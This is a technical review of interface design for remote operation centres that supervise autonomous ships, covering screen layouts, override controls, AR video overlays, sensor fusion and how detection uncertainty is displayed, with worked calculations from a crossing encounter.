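| Reach Remote | Two uncrewed survey vessels | Pilots, number not disclosed | Shared platform with live video, sensor data and logs; desk layout not disclosed | Not disclosed | Remote operation; ships per pilot not disclosed |
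| Ocean Infinity, coastal surveillance | "Multiple" | A "small" team | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Operators monitor and intervene when required |
| OMS, Singapore | Number not disclosed | Master mariners as pilots, with surveyors and project teams | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Continuous watch |
| Seafar | Nine | Licensed operators, number not disclosed | A control station; details not disclosed | Remote control of the ship; devices not disclosed | One operator for several ships |

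Massterly's figure of three ships per person applies to engineering. The bridge crews are still aboard, so the trial does not show that one person could handle the crossing encounter on any of three ships. SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* says the next goals are to get approval to move the navigator ashore, and then the captain. Kongsberg writes that the centre can take over and steer a ship if necessary, but does not describe the controls or say how often anyone has used them.

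The technician on the first three-ship shift told Workboat365 that "it's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work." Much of what he knew about the ships therefore came from people on board who could see outside. The same screens might be less useful to him once the crew have left.

None of these accounts gives the number of screens per operator or the position of the override. The OMS centre passed an inspection against an industry recommended practice, IMCA M272, but MarineLink doesn't report what the inspectors thought of the displays. A buyer would learn more about the layout by watching an operator work a shift.

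### What stays in view

Yang (2026) presents a much more detailed layout in *Designing a Remote Supervisory Operation Interface for Autonomous Urban Passenger Ferries*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. The layout is for a desk where one operator supervises five ferries. The ferries would have safety staff aboard, and the operator would never steer them. Yang worked with Cstrider, a project developing autonomous ferries for the city's river, and drew on research literature, four interviews or discussions, and several rounds of prototypes.

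| Screen | What it shows | What the operator can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Left, 34-inch ultrawide | Map of the river with ferries, quays and routes, beside a list of ferries | Compare ferries, select one, open common actions |
| Right, 27-inch | The selected event, its evidence, the software's recommendation and the possible responses | Communicate and give commands |
| Five vessel screens, 24-inch | One ferry each: route progress, local map, cameras, passengers, system health, recent events | Only read |

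The left screen helps operators see which ferry needs attention. An early draft used a general city map, which devoted much of its space to streets and buildings, so Yang replaced it with a view of the river corridor. Ferries with a warning or delay stand out in the list, while normal ones stay visible but less prominent. Yang emphasises the ferries that need attention partly because operators in a simulator study performed worse with three vessels than with one.

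The vessel screens keep the other four ferries in sight while the operator deals with one, but they take up a lot of space. By their stated sizes, they make up about 63% of the desk's screen area, and side by side they would stretch about 2.7 metres. Every extra ferry needs another screen. An operator looking at the right-hand screen also can't read small text two metres away, so a change there would have to be large or coloured to attract attention.

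Other developers are trying to show less. Massterly and Kongsberg Maritime are working on fleet dashboards and "traffic light" displays that need little attention, according to Workboat365. These displays scale better, since six lights fit in a corner of one screen, but a green light doesn't show what the ship is about to do.

Adding a screen for every system can make operators' work harder. Man and Persson visited a centre with up to 13 screens per workstation, fed by different subsystems. In one centre, navigation, power management, alarms, cameras and communication each had a separate display with its own logic. Participants said they had to scan the displays constantly and got tired on long watches. Experienced mariners also worried that after switching ships they would confuse the new ship with the previous one, for example by misremembering the battery level.

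Alarms are also spread across several panels. Engineers on one hybrid ferry had to handle them that way, and estimated that nearly half were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. On another ferry, a blackout could set off hundreds of alarms at once. These are engineers' recollections from ships, not measurements from a remote centre, but a centre that copied those panels for six ships would have the same problem with each one. Man and Persson advise combining and ranking alarms. Both work for ABB, which sells ship automation, but their advice doesn't depend on any one supplier's product.

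A sensible minimum for permanent display is each ship's name, position, next planned manoeuvre, highest alert and link status, and the person responsible for the ship. Link status is included because links fail. Man and Persson saw a connection drop during one visit, and Kongsberg Maritime reports that seagulls nesting on the satellite antennas occasionally interrupted the link to Reach Remote 1.

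### What opens on demand

On Yang's desk, detail appears on the right screen when the operator selects an event from a queue. If a ferry's positioning becomes unreliable, the screen shows the affected area, nearby traffic, the effect on arrival time, and the software's recommendation with its reasons and confidence. The possible responses include holding the ferry, continuing with restrictions and calling the crew. A request for help from a passenger would bring the cabin camera forward instead. The cameras support a decision about the event, and Yang avoids filling the desk with them. (The next section deals with video.)

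After a command, the screen shows whether the ferry has accepted, executed or rejected it. A timeline records what happened, so an operator taking over the desk can reconstruct the incident.

Grouping information by event saves the operator from collecting it across several panels, but the software then determines what counts as an event. Yang keeps routine departures, dockings and obstacle avoidance out of the queue. The reason is convincing for departures. If five ferries each left a quay every 15 minutes, an operator who had to approve every departure would get 20 requests an hour and might soon approve them without looking. Yang leaves the local safety check to the staff aboard and lets the operator stop a departure.

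The same rule is riskier for collision avoidance. In the crossing encounter, the planner's 40° turn to starboard is ordinary obstacle avoidance, so this desk would log it without adding it to the queue. It would handle the 16° turn to port the same way, because the planner would classify that turn as equally routine. Yang's list of what the vessel screens should show doesn't include the next planned manoeuvre either, so the operator might learn of the turn only when the heading changed.

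The planned track could instead appear on the vessel screen as soon as the planner selects it, without a sound or a request for approval. An operator who happened to look would see the turn coming. A turn that crossed another ship's bow, or left less than an agreed passing distance, could enter the queue automatically. This rule would add some entries in heavy traffic, so a centre should measure how many before adopting it.

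### Where controls and override sit

Operators need different controls to change a ship's route, order a manoeuvre and move the rudder directly. *Sailing with a Ghost Ship* (Jung, 2017) takes these three levels from earlier research. In the crossing encounter, an operator could move a waypoint on the chart, order a heading of 040°, or move the rudder by hand. The first two suit a mouse or touchscreen. For direct rudder control, Man and Persson heard concerns about tablets, which offer limited precision and no tactile feedback.

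Yang's early drafts put action buttons on several screens, next to information meant only for monitoring, so it was unclear where the operator should act. The final design groups commands on the right-hand screen, next to the evidence for them, and the vessel screens have no buttons. This makes a stray press on the wrong ferry less likely and gives the operator one place to look for a response.

The disadvantage is that an operator who sees danger on a vessel screen can't act there. They have to select the ferry, move to the right-hand screen and find the emergency stop, although the left-hand screen may also offer protected access to it. Both routes depend on the screens' software, so a cargo-ship centre that copied this layout would struggle to meet the MASS Code's override requirements.

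A remote operation centre could keep ordinary commands on one screen and add separate physical controls for taking over a ship. A single takeover control shared by all ships needs little space, but the operator has to select the ship first, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely. A guarded switch for each ship, in a fixed position and labelled with the ship's name, avoids this step. For six ships or fewer, separate switches seem safer because they still work if the selection software fails.

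To take over a ship, an operator needs working rudder and engine controls as well as the switch that transfers control. These controls must be set to match the ship's present state, or the ship may lurch during the transfer. Yang's design leaves out all direct steering, so a centre that needs it will have to find room for levers, and its operators will have to practise using them.

### From the fleet view to one ship

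SEAMLESS, a research project on automated cargo transport with 26 partners, rearranges the screens when a ship has a problem. SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime are developing the project's link between ships and shore crews, and the partners demonstrated the supervision of several vessels in the Oslofjord in late May 2026. According to SINTEF, when an alert reports a problem on one ship, the screens switch from showing only critical information to the overview that operators already use for Reach Remote 1. If several ships have problems at once, another crew takes over.

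This arrangement lets the same desk serve a quiet fleet and a single ship in trouble. It also saves space, which would matter in the mobile centre the project showed in Horten. ETP-Logistics' *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* (2026) reports that the centre combines navigation, sensor, communication and logistics data in one interface, so the operator needn't search separate systems.

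SINTEF doesn't describe what the Reach Remote 1 overview contains, whether any fleet display remains beside it, or whether the screens change by themselves. If the fleet view disappears, the operator can miss a second alert. If the screens change without warning, someone about to press a button for one ship may press whatever has just replaced it. Even a change that causes no error slows the operator, who has to find everything again, and the crossing encounter leaves only about two minutes to start the turn.

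Yang's fixed screens avoid those problems. The map stays on the left and the selected event always opens on the right, so the operator can look from one to the other without the layout changing. The drawback is that one screen may sit nearly empty for hours. A centre with room for two large screens could combine the approaches by keeping the fleet on one screen and changing the other only after the operator presses the alert. If nobody responds within a set time, the alert should go to a colleague.

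The second crew needs as much planning as the screens. Under SEAMLESS, responsibility is passed on when several ships are in trouble, so someone may receive a ship in the middle of an emergency. In the Nordic centre, a backup operator takes over the fleet watch while the first operator stays with the incident they already understand. That seems the better first step, because a quiet ship is easier to take over. As at any handover, whoever takes the watch also has to take over its unfinished alerts.

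### Checking a layout for faults

Two people from Cstrider who already knew the project reviewed Yang's prototype. They looked at scenarios on the screens and answered questions about which ferry needed attention, why, and what might happen next. They understood the division between fleet, event and vessel screens, but found some text too small and some colours unclear. They also found details that didn't match between the left and right screens, and some information cards looked like buttons.

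They also found the predicted times hard to interpret, and wanted judgements instead of technical values, such as a "strong" connection rather than a delay of 28 milliseconds. Such labels suit a quick check of the fleet. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that delays of more than about a second may be unacceptable in urgent manoeuvres, and 28 milliseconds is far below that. An operator who is about to steer should still be able to see the exact figure.

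Two reviewers assessed the design without a live simulation or another layout for comparison. Their review could find faults but couldn't show that the design helps anyone supervise ferries more safely, and Yang doesn't claim that it does.

The checklist below combines faults from Yang's drafts and review, concerns from the Nordic study, and inferences from the layouts above. An assessor can look for the signs it lists during a trial shift.

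| Layout fault | How it shows in use |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and commands share several screens | Operators hesitate over where to act, or two people act on the same ship |
| One ship has different labels, colours or alert levels on two screens | Operators stop to check whether both screens show the same event |
| Information cards look like buttons | Operators press things that do nothing and overlook the real controls |
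| The selected ship's name is hard to see | Operators quote another ship's route or battery level, or send it a command |
| Each system has its own screen and logic | Operators scan constantly and take longer to find a value late in the shift |
| One fault raises alarms on several panels | Operators silence alarms in batches without reading them |
| The single-ship view hides the fleet | After an incident, operators can't say what the other ships were doing |
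| Screens rearrange themselves | Presses land on the wrong item, and operators search for things they had just found |
| The override requires selecting a ship first | Takeover is slower when another ship is selected, and fails when the software freezes |
| Planned manoeuvres appear only in the log | Operators notice a turn after the heading has changed |

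## Video, augmented-reality overlays and virtual bridges

Camera pictures let an operator see what the software has missed, such as the small fishing boat in the crossing encounter. A centre can show the pictures separately, join them into a panorama, or display them in a headset. It can also replace them with a computer-drawn scene, sometimes called a virtual bridge. Augmented reality (AR) adds labels and other graphics to the real view or the video.

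### Four views from the ship

| View | Shows well | Hides | Needs from the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate camera feeds | Detail, especially through a zoom lens | Which way each camera faces, and anything in the gaps between them | One video stream per camera in use |
| Stitched panorama on a video wall | Directions all round the ship, for several people at once | Small objects, and close objects where two pictures join | The most capacity, unless the ship sends a coarse picture |
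| Headset showing the panorama | Directions, which the operator finds by turning their head | The desk, the other ships and colleagues | The same as the panorama |
| Synthetic 3D scene | Coast, charted marks and tracked ships, even at night or in fog | Everything that is neither charted nor tracked | Little, because the ship sends numbers instead of pictures |

The detail in a video image depends on how many pixels cover each degree of view. In a 1,920-pixel-wide picture covering 60°, a 10-metre fishing boat seen side-on at 2 nautical miles would be between four and five pixels long. On a panorama that spreads 360° across 3,840 pixels, it would be less than two pixels long. A zoom lens covering 10° would give it about 30 pixels, enough to recognise a boat, but the operator would first have to know where to point the lens. A centre therefore needs a wide view to see which direction a vessel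 is in and a narrow view to identify it.

Both views must also fit within the link's bandwidth. If each video feed took 4 megabits per second, six would need 24. Lager, Topp and Malec (2020), in *VR Teleoperation to support a GPS-free Positioning System in a Marine Environment*, designed a system for a small vessel whose satellite antenna could carry only 256 kilobits per second. It sends a coarse panorama of about 30 kilobytes every ten seconds and a sharper 3-kilobyte image of wherever the operator is pointing every second. Together these take 48 kilobits per second, less than a fifth of the link's capacity. However, the panorama goes out of date between updates, since a boat making 20 knots covers about 100 metres in ten seconds.

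A synthetic scene needs even less data. Fifty tracks of 40 bytes each, sent once a second, would take 16 kilobits per second. The centre's computer can also move the scene forward to make up for the delay, as Lager and colleagues do using the ship's heading and speed. But operators may be even less likely to suspect an undetected boat when they see a realistic sea than when they see a blank patch of chart.

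The acceptable delay depends on the task. Lager and colleagues argue that ships suit remote operation because decisions at sea usually allow seconds or minutes. That holds for supervising the crossing encounter, but not for steering alongside a quay, where specialists interviewed by Man and Persson thought a delay of more than about a second might be too long. A headset has a stricter limit because the picture has to follow the operator's head almost instantly. The centre should therefore store the whole panorama locally and select the visible part there, without waiting for the ship.

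### How an overlay places a label

Just under eight minutes into the crossing encounter, if neither ship has manoeuvred, the other ship is 2 nautical miles (3,704 metres) away on a bearing of 050°. Suppose own ship has a camera 25 metres above the water, pointing 45° to starboard of the bow. Its picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60°. The software then places the label in five steps:

1. It describes the camera. The installer measures where the camera is, which way it points and how the lens distorts the picture. The field of view gives a scale factor, f, of 960 / tan 30° = 1,663 pixels.
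2. It finds the target's position relative to the camera. Satellite positions refer to an antenna, which on a long ship may be 100 metres from the camera, so the software has to correct for the difference.
3. It subtracts the ship's heading and the camera's angle from the target's bearing. Here 50° − 0° − 45° puts the target 5° to the right of the picture's centre.
4. It corrects for roll and pitch. If own ship rolls 5° to starboard, this camera tips down by about 3.5° and the other ship moves up the picture by about 100 pixels. Without the correction, the label would stay behind in the water below it.
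5. It projects the direction onto the screen. With own ship level, the label goes 1,663 × tan 5° = 145 pixels right of centre. The other ship's waterline is 11 pixels below centre, because the camera looks slightly down on it.

Procee and colleagues point out that a see-through headset on a crewed bridge must also account for where the officer is standing and looking. Any error in tracking the officer's head moves the label off the real ship. In a remote centre, the computer can draw the label into the video before showing it, so the label stays on the ship when the operator turns their head. Overlays are therefore easier to align there than on a bridge, provided the ship sends accurate data.

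### Heading errors and delay

If the heading in step 3 is wrong by 1°, the label moves sideways by

3,704 × tan 1° = 65 metres

That is 29 pixels on this camera. A 150-metre ship seen side-on takes up 2.3° of the view, so its label would still touch it, but a 25-metre tug takes up only 0.4°, so its label would miss it.

The label could then end up on another vessel, even one far from the tug. A fishing boat 1 mile away can appear 1° to the side of a tug 2 miles away. The operator would see the tug's name and comfortable CPA on the fishing boat, and might stop worrying about a boat on a collision course. Errors of this size are realistic, since the compass in the field trial by Lager and colleagues was accurate to 0.5°, which alone allows a shift of 32 metres at 2 miles.

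Delay causes a different error. If the software combines a video frame with a ship position recorded one second later, it draws the label as though the camera were further along than it was when it captured the frame. At 12 knots, the difference is 12 × 1,852 / 3,600 = 6.2 metres.

| Distance to a stationary object abeam | Sideways shift from a 1° heading error | Angular error from one second's mismatch at 12 knots |
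|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nautical miles | 3 metres | 1.9° |
| 0.5 nautical miles | 16 metres | 0.4° |
| 2 nautical miles | 65 metres | 0.1° |
| 4 nautical miles | 129 metres | 0.05° |

Heading errors therefore matter most for distant ships, while a time mismatch matters most close to a quay. During a turn, however, a time mismatch also causes a heading error. If own ship swings at 1° per second as it begins its 40° turn, a one-second mismatch between picture and heading produces a 1° heading error, which moves every label. The labels would be least reliable during the manoeuvre that the operator is trying to check.

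To keep labels aligned with the video, the system should record the time of every picture and measurement, and draw each label using the heading and positions at the moment the camera took the picture. The whole view is still delayed, and the screen should show by how much, because a well-aligned picture gives no other sign of delay.

### Tests on crewed bridges

In the largest experiment here, *Impacts of Wearable Augmented Reality Displays on operator performance* (Rowen, Grabowski and colleagues, 2019), 211 licensed mariners each took a simulated container ship into or out of New York harbour. The runs lasted about 30 minutes, the last part with poor visibility, strong currents and equipment failures. Of the mariners, 140 wore Google Glass, which showed course, speed, closest point of approach and similar values as text, and 71 used only the conventional displays.

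The mariners with the glasses kept closer to their planned track and scored higher on seamanship and on two measures of situation awareness. They did not pass other ships at significantly safer distances. They took slightly longer to answer requests for information, with a median of 6.3 seconds against 5.8. Thirteen per cent reported slight physical discomfort and 16% visual discomfort.

This is good evidence for putting scattered information in one place, but weak evidence for overlaying labels on ships, because the text was not attached to anything in the view. The glasses gathered values that were spread around the bridge, and Rowen and colleagues suggest testing an ordinary display that does the same. A remote centre might get much of the benefit from a well-designed panel.

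In Houweling's thesis, *AR me hearties*, 17 participants worked with and without an AR interface. Average situation awareness was 14% higher with AR, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants strongly preferred AR and spent significantly less time looking down at their instruments. The thesis reports a 266% reduction, which is impossible, so only the direction is usable. *An Approach for Measuring The Effects of Augmented Reality on Human Performance* (Houweling, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) links more time looking down to the spread of screens on bridges. The benefit of looking down less largely disappears ashore, where the operator has no window to look out of. The remaining benefit is that the operator does not have to match a ship in the video with a symbol on the chart.

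Petermann tried a simpler device, a ring two metres across with two rows of lights that indicate traffic, buoys, land and shallow water in poor visibility. It is meant for both bridges and remote centres. Twelve navigation students tested it in a bridge simulator, and Petermann reports a substantial improvement in situation awareness. A small heading error matters less for a light that only shows a direction than for a label that identifies a particular vessel.

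Much of the design work on maritime augmented reality comes from the Ocean Industries Concept Lab, the group behind OpenBridge. Nordby (2021) proposed dividing the view into zones for different kinds of information, and was then testing the idea aboard ships and in virtual reality. In *A User Interface Design Framework for Augmented-Reality-Supported Maritime Navigation*, Nordby, Fauske and colleagues (2024) developed a way to show data about points of interest, such as vessels, and suggested adding the same data to video in remote centres.

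The lab's OpenAR project aims to turn such work into open-source designs. The Research Council of Norway lists Kongsberg Maritime and the Norwegian Maritime Authority among its partners. Nordby said in Maritime Reporter (2024) that most demonstrations so far had displayed points of interest; labels for planned manoeuvres are therefore less developed than labels for ships.

The University of Bergen's *Augmented reality in maritime operations* describes a doctoral project that includes a field study on three voyages in Norwegian coastal waters. In *A Field Study of Multi-User Augmented Reality to Facilitate Collaborative Ship Navigation*, van den Oever, Fjeld and colleagues found that labelled pins and shared visual cues helped navigators gather information and understand the situation together. They also identified risks of overreliance and mental overload. A crew member could use the same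 pins to mark a boat for an operator on shore, both in the operator's video and on the chart.

A British university's workshops on autonomous and remote surface vessel operations (ARSVO) exposed a problem that an AR overlay could help with, although they did not test AR. The participants were 75 navigation cadets and, later, a group of serving navigators. In a bridge simulator, the organisers moved the ship's satellite position 300 metres further east every two minutes while the ship passed Land's End in fog. Cadets and less experienced navigators took an average of eight minutes to notice, by which time the error was 1.2 kilometres. The senior navigators noticed almost at once. Laying the radar picture over the chart would have revealed the mismatch.

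A video overlay could reveal it in the same way. Suppose a charted lighthouse stands 2 miles north of the ship. Its label would be 4.6° away from the real tower after two minutes of this false drift, and 18° away after eight minutes. Labels for ships tracked by the ship's own radar would stay in place, because radar measures from the ship itself. An overlay should therefore include a few fixed landmarks, even when no one needs them for navigation. But in fog like that of the exercise, the lighthouse might not be visible on camera, and the operator would still need radar.

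### Tests ashore

Lager and colleagues used the landmark check to correct a boat's position that software had estimated without GPS. They recorded a boat trip through the Västervik archipelago in Sweden, then had 16 people, mostly from Lund University and a shipyard, supervise it from an office. For 20 minutes, each participant wore a headset that showed a 3D model of the coast with the real panorama above it. They pointed to the same landmark in both, which gave the software a bearing for the correction.

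The corrections significantly improved the position. Half the participants saw suggested landmarks, which made their pointing more accurate but limited their choice. The others could use any landmark, but if they pointed slightly too high in the model, they selected a place further away and gave a false correction. The experiment shows that people can find and reduce a position error over a very slow link, but it did not test whether they could avoid a collision.

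All 16 used headsets because performance in an earlier experiment by the same group had been best with a virtual-reality headset, followed by a 3D view on a laptop and then a 2D one.

Gregor (2023) reported a less favourable result for headsets in *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust*. In his simulation, 39 people supervised a container ship sailing through Arctic ice with three uncrewed boats and a drone. They could switch between seven panoramic cameras. Each person used a large television, a curved projection screen and a headset, and answered questions three times in each run.

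Participants, most of them undergraduates, preferred the television to the curved screen and the headset, but showed signs of better situation awareness with the curved screen. The headset produced moderate trust and more motion sickness. All three set-ups included an electronic chart, so the experiment compares ways of showing video and cannot establish whether video is better than a chart and radar alone.

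The two results can both be right, because pointing at landmarks all around the ship suits a headset, while watching a slow voyage and reading a console may not. Other comparisons are mixed too. Gregor cites a study by Fabris and colleagues in which 11 people operated a ground vehicle remotely, and adding an AR headset to the monitor made very little difference to situation awareness. In *A Method of Ship Handling Training set in Augmented Reality*, 24 people tried to hold a ship stationary in rough weather, and there was no significant difference between a see-through headset and a simulator screen when both showed a 3D object.

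*An Augmented Reality Periscope for Submarines with Extended Visual Classification* describes a task closer to a remote operator's. Nineteen experienced submarine officers wore a headset to scan the horizon in a 45-second recording while software identified ships and estimated their distance. The researchers relied on questionnaires, which can record officers' opinions of a display but not how many ships they miss.

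A centre considering an overlay still lacks the comparison it most needs, in which qualified operators handle the same encounters with chart and radar alone, with plain video added, and with labelled video added. Without the plain-video condition, a buyer can't tell whether any improvement comes from the labels or the cameras.

### Clutter and missing labels

Fraunhofer CML's *Increasing Maritime Situational Awareness by Augmented Reality Solutions* warns that more information does not necessarily improve situation awareness. Houweling's participants also worried about clutter. In a busy strait, forty labels could cover the small boats that the video is meant to show.

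One answer is to control where information appears. In *A Human Factors Study on the Interface Structure Design of AR-HUD*, Yoo, Kang and colleagues designed a display for small vessels that divides the view into zones around the horizon and keeps the centre for essential data. A remote centre could place text over the sky, with a thin line down to each ship, and leave the water clear.

Another option is to label fewer ships, but this can worsen a more serious problem. An operator used to labels may look only at labelled objects and assume that an unlabelled patch of sea is empty. If the software also omits labels for ships it classifies as unimportant, the operator can't tell whether an unlabelled ship was judged harmless or never detected. Every tracked object should therefore keep at least a small mark, with full text only for the ship that triggered the alert and any the operator selects.

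Even then, the fishing boat that the sensors have missed will have no mark. In the simulator experiment described in *The effect of a superimposed display on navigational performance*, participants could place a cursor on an unidentified object in the outside view, and the system calculated its position and added it to the radar plotting display. In a remote centre, the same feature could send the fishing boat's position to the planner, which could then recalculate the 40° turn. A position calculated from one camera is rough, particularly at long range, so the planner should allow for error.

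The operator still has to notice the boat first. A button that hides all the labels would help, but only if the operator remembered to press it. The software could instead show the plain picture for the first five seconds after an alert and then add the labels. With about two minutes to start the turn in the crossing encounter, the operator can spare five seconds. The screen should also mark any direction in which a camera is blocked or detection is not working. (The next section covers how to show the certainty of each detection.)

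Trials would show whether these measures work. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) studied how unreliable AR affects soldiers searching for targets, and noted that such systems are rarely perfect. A centre could run a similar test in which the software deliberately leaves some boats unlabelled, and compare how many of those boats operators miss with the labels on and off.

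### Motion sickness and the case against headsets

Gregor cites a study by Martirosov and colleagues of 89 people, in which a headset caused severe sickness and many participants could not finish ten minutes. A surrounding projection caused less sickness. Sickness was fairly low in another experiment he cites, on flying drones, so the content and the way people move through it also matter. Keeping the horizon level, as Gregor did on the television and the curved screen, should help. The operator would then no longer see the ship roll, so the display should show the roll angle separately.

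Even a comfortable headset works poorly at a group desk, because an operator wearing one can't see the other five ships, a colleague's gesture or the guarded override switch. Reproducing the desk inside the headset would make the override depend on the headset's software. A panorama on the wall with a zoomed-in picture beside it gives most of the same view and keeps the rest of the room visible. A headset makes more sense at a separate single-ship station, like the one in Rolls-Royce's concept.

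## Showing what the sensors detect and how certain it is

An operator judging a planned turn needs to distinguish a ship confirmed by three sensors from a shape that one camera picked up a minute ago. The two look the same if every ship symbol on the chart has the same outline.

### From several sensors to one track

*NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines AIS, radar and a camera, and was tested on 135 minutes of data from a ship near Zhoushan, China. Its software builds a track in three stages.

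The method first pairs AIS reports with radar echoes. For each possible pair, it compares position, speed and course, and divides each difference by the error expected for that quantity. It rejects pairs whose differences are too large and chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total difference. In the tests, 83% of the pairs it reported were correct, and it found 80% of the true pairs.

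It then merges each pair into one position, speed and course, giving more weight to the more accurate sensor:

radar's weight = AIS variance / (AIS variance + radar variance)

The variance, or average squared error, stays constant for AIS but grows with distance for radar. Liu and colleagues write that the positions of nearby ships therefore rely more on radar. But with their published constants, radar would get only about 0.01% of the weight even at zero distance, so either the constants or the description must be wrong. A buyer should ask for the actual weights, because a radar icon beside a symbol doesn't show how much the radar contributed.

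Finally, the software matches the track to a ship in the camera picture. The ship's horizontal position in the picture gives its bearing, and the height of its waterline gives a rough distance, since nearer ships appear lower. Matching by both was right 97% of the time in open water and 75% in narrow channels. Matching by bearing alone was right only 32% of the time overall, because several ships often lie in nearly the same direction. A wrong match can label one ship with another's name.

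Lidar can also be used in the same process at short range. For example, the tracker in *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) uses lidar and a camera to follow a vessel from shore.

Tracks also have to continue when a sensor fails. When Liu and colleagues simulated an AIS failure, switching straight to radar made the track jump by 210 metres. Their software instead extrapolates the old track and gradually fades it out, which cut the jump to 23 metres. The smaller jump is better for the planner, but the larger one would have alerted an operator that something had changed, so a display that uses the smoothed track needs another way to show that AIS has been lost.

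### Four kinds of uncertainty

An operator can be unsure whether an object exists, what it is, where it is or where it is going. A single "confidence" figure would not distinguish between these doubts. The operator may be sure that a ship is there but unsure of its course, and that calls for a different response than being unsure whether the ship is there at all.

| Question | Example | Suitable form |
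|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | A faint shape that could be a boat or a wave | Hollow symbol until confirmed, with icons for the sensors that detect it |
| What is it? | A vessel that could be a tug or a fishing boat | Short text label that starts as "unknown" |
| Where is it? | A radar echo 4 miles away | Ellipse around the symbol, with the age of the last detection |
| Where is it going? | A ship heading somewhere between 265° and 275° | Fan of future positions |

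**Existence.** The source icons should distinguish a sensor that covers an area and detects nothing from one whose view is blocked. If radar covers an area and has no echo where AIS reports a ship, one of them is probably wrong. If a container stack blocks the camera, the lack of a camera detection isn't evidence either way. A hollow symbol also must not look unimportant, because a second sensor may never confirm a small wooden boat without AIS.

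**Identity.** *Applying Insights on Categorisation, Communication, and Dynamic Decision-Making* (Edmunds, Harris and Osman, 2022) describes how junior operators on Royal Navy ships treat every new contact as "unknown" until the evidence passes a threshold. This is a sensible default for a remote centre too. The research reviewed in the paper suggests that operators favour information that fits their first guess and that people use fewer cues when busy, so an early label of "tug" could be hard to correct. When the software is unsure of the type, "vessel" is a safer label. The type can also change which ship gives way, since under the COLREGs a ship under engine power must normally keep clear of one engaged in fishing.

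The ellipse showing uncertainty in a ship's position should usually be wider across the line of sight than along it. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the resolution of a common type of ship's radar as 1 to 15 metres in distance and 0.5° to 1° in angle. At 4 nautical miles, 1° spans 129 metres. Resolution is the smallest separation at which radar can tell two objects apart, so the position error for a single ship is normally smaller, but it has a similar shape.

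The legend also has to define the ellipse. If errors follow a normal distribution, an ellipse that extends one standard deviation from its centre along each axis contains the true position only 39% of the time. To contain it 95% of the time, the ellipse must be 2.45 times as long and as wide.

The age of the last detection matters because software often keeps moving a ship's symbol after the sensors lose that ship. The uncertainty ellipse should grow during that time. The age should also include any delay on the link to shore, or a track could look current in the centre when its data is already old.

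### The encounter with an uncertain course

In the crossing encounter, the tracked heading of the other ship is 270°. Suppose the true heading could be 5° either way. At 275° the ship moves west at 10 × cos 5° = 9.96 knots and north at 10 × sin 5° = 0.87 knots. On own ship's present course, the relative speeds become u = −9.96 and w = 0.87 − 12 = −11.13:

CPA = |2.83 × (−11.13) − 2.83 × (−9.96)| / √(9.96² + 11.13²) = 0.22 nautical miles

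The same calculation for other headings gives:

| Other ship's true heading | CPA on present course (nautical miles) | CPA after an immediate 40° turn (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 260° | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 265° | 0.51 | 1.06 |
| 270° | 0.36 | 1.21 |
| 275° | 0.22 | 1.35 |
| 280° | 0.08 | 1.50 |

With an error of up to 5°, CPA on the present course lies between 0.22 and 0.51 miles, or roughly 410 to 940 metres. A display that showed only the single figure of 0.36 miles would hide a range almost as wide as the figure itself. After the planned turn, CPA lies between 1.06 and 1.35 miles, so it stays above 1 mile even at the low end. An operator who sees both ranges can tell that, despite the uncertainty, own ship has to turn and the planned turn is large enough.

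The other ship's most dangerous heading is different before and after the turn. On the present course, own ship passes ahead, and the danger is that the other ship is heading slightly north of west. After the turn, own ship passes astern, and the danger is that the other ship is heading slightly south of west. The software therefore has to calculate the range separately for each plan instead of using one pessimistic heading for both.

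The uncertainty also reduces the time the operator has to start the turn. If the other ship's course is exact, the turn can start about two minutes after the alert and still leave 1 mile between the ships, but if the other ship is really heading 265°, the operator has only about half a minute. A designer who based the alert time on the single course figure would set it about a minute and a half too late.

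An error of 5° may be optimistic. Liu and colleagues checked the NavEYE tracks against a GPS logger on a 62-metre ferry, and the combined course was wrong by 9.86° on average. With an error of 10°, the turn could leave only 0.91 miles, and an error of about 7° is enough to use up the margin. One ferry on one route is limited evidence, and a ship holding a steady course in open water should be easier to track. But the result shows why the fan should use the error estimated for each track instead of a fixed 5°.

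On the chart, a fan drawn to the time of closest approach would reach about 0.22 miles to either side of the predicted track. The fan and own ship's planned track need matching time marks. Without them, an operator could mistake any overlap between the fan and the planned track for a collision, even if the ships would pass through that water ten minutes apart.

### When a score is a probability

A machine-learning detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a score, usually from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9 for a ship means a 90% chance that a ship is there only if the detector is calibrated. In the example from *Model-Agnostic Multi-Agent Perception Framework* (2022), calibration means that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), from a Danish project on autonomous ships,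 states that the usual way of producing scores commonly leads to overconfidence.

To check calibration, an assessor collects detections whose correctness is known, groups them by score, and compares the average score in each group with the share that were correct. A reliability diagram plots one against the other. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and, as *Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (2025) explains, points below it show overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

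| Average score | Detections | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

On average, the scores are 13 percentage points too high, but the error can be dangerously larger for some groups of detections. Suppose that 360 of the 400 detections in the last row are labelled as large ships, and 90% of those are correct, while the other 40 are labelled as small boats, and only 40% of those are correct. Together they give the 85% in the table, but a small-boat detection scored at 0.95 is more likely to be a false alarm than a boat. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026)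 describes earlier work that also grouped detections by the size and position of the box, and a maritime assessor should do the same.

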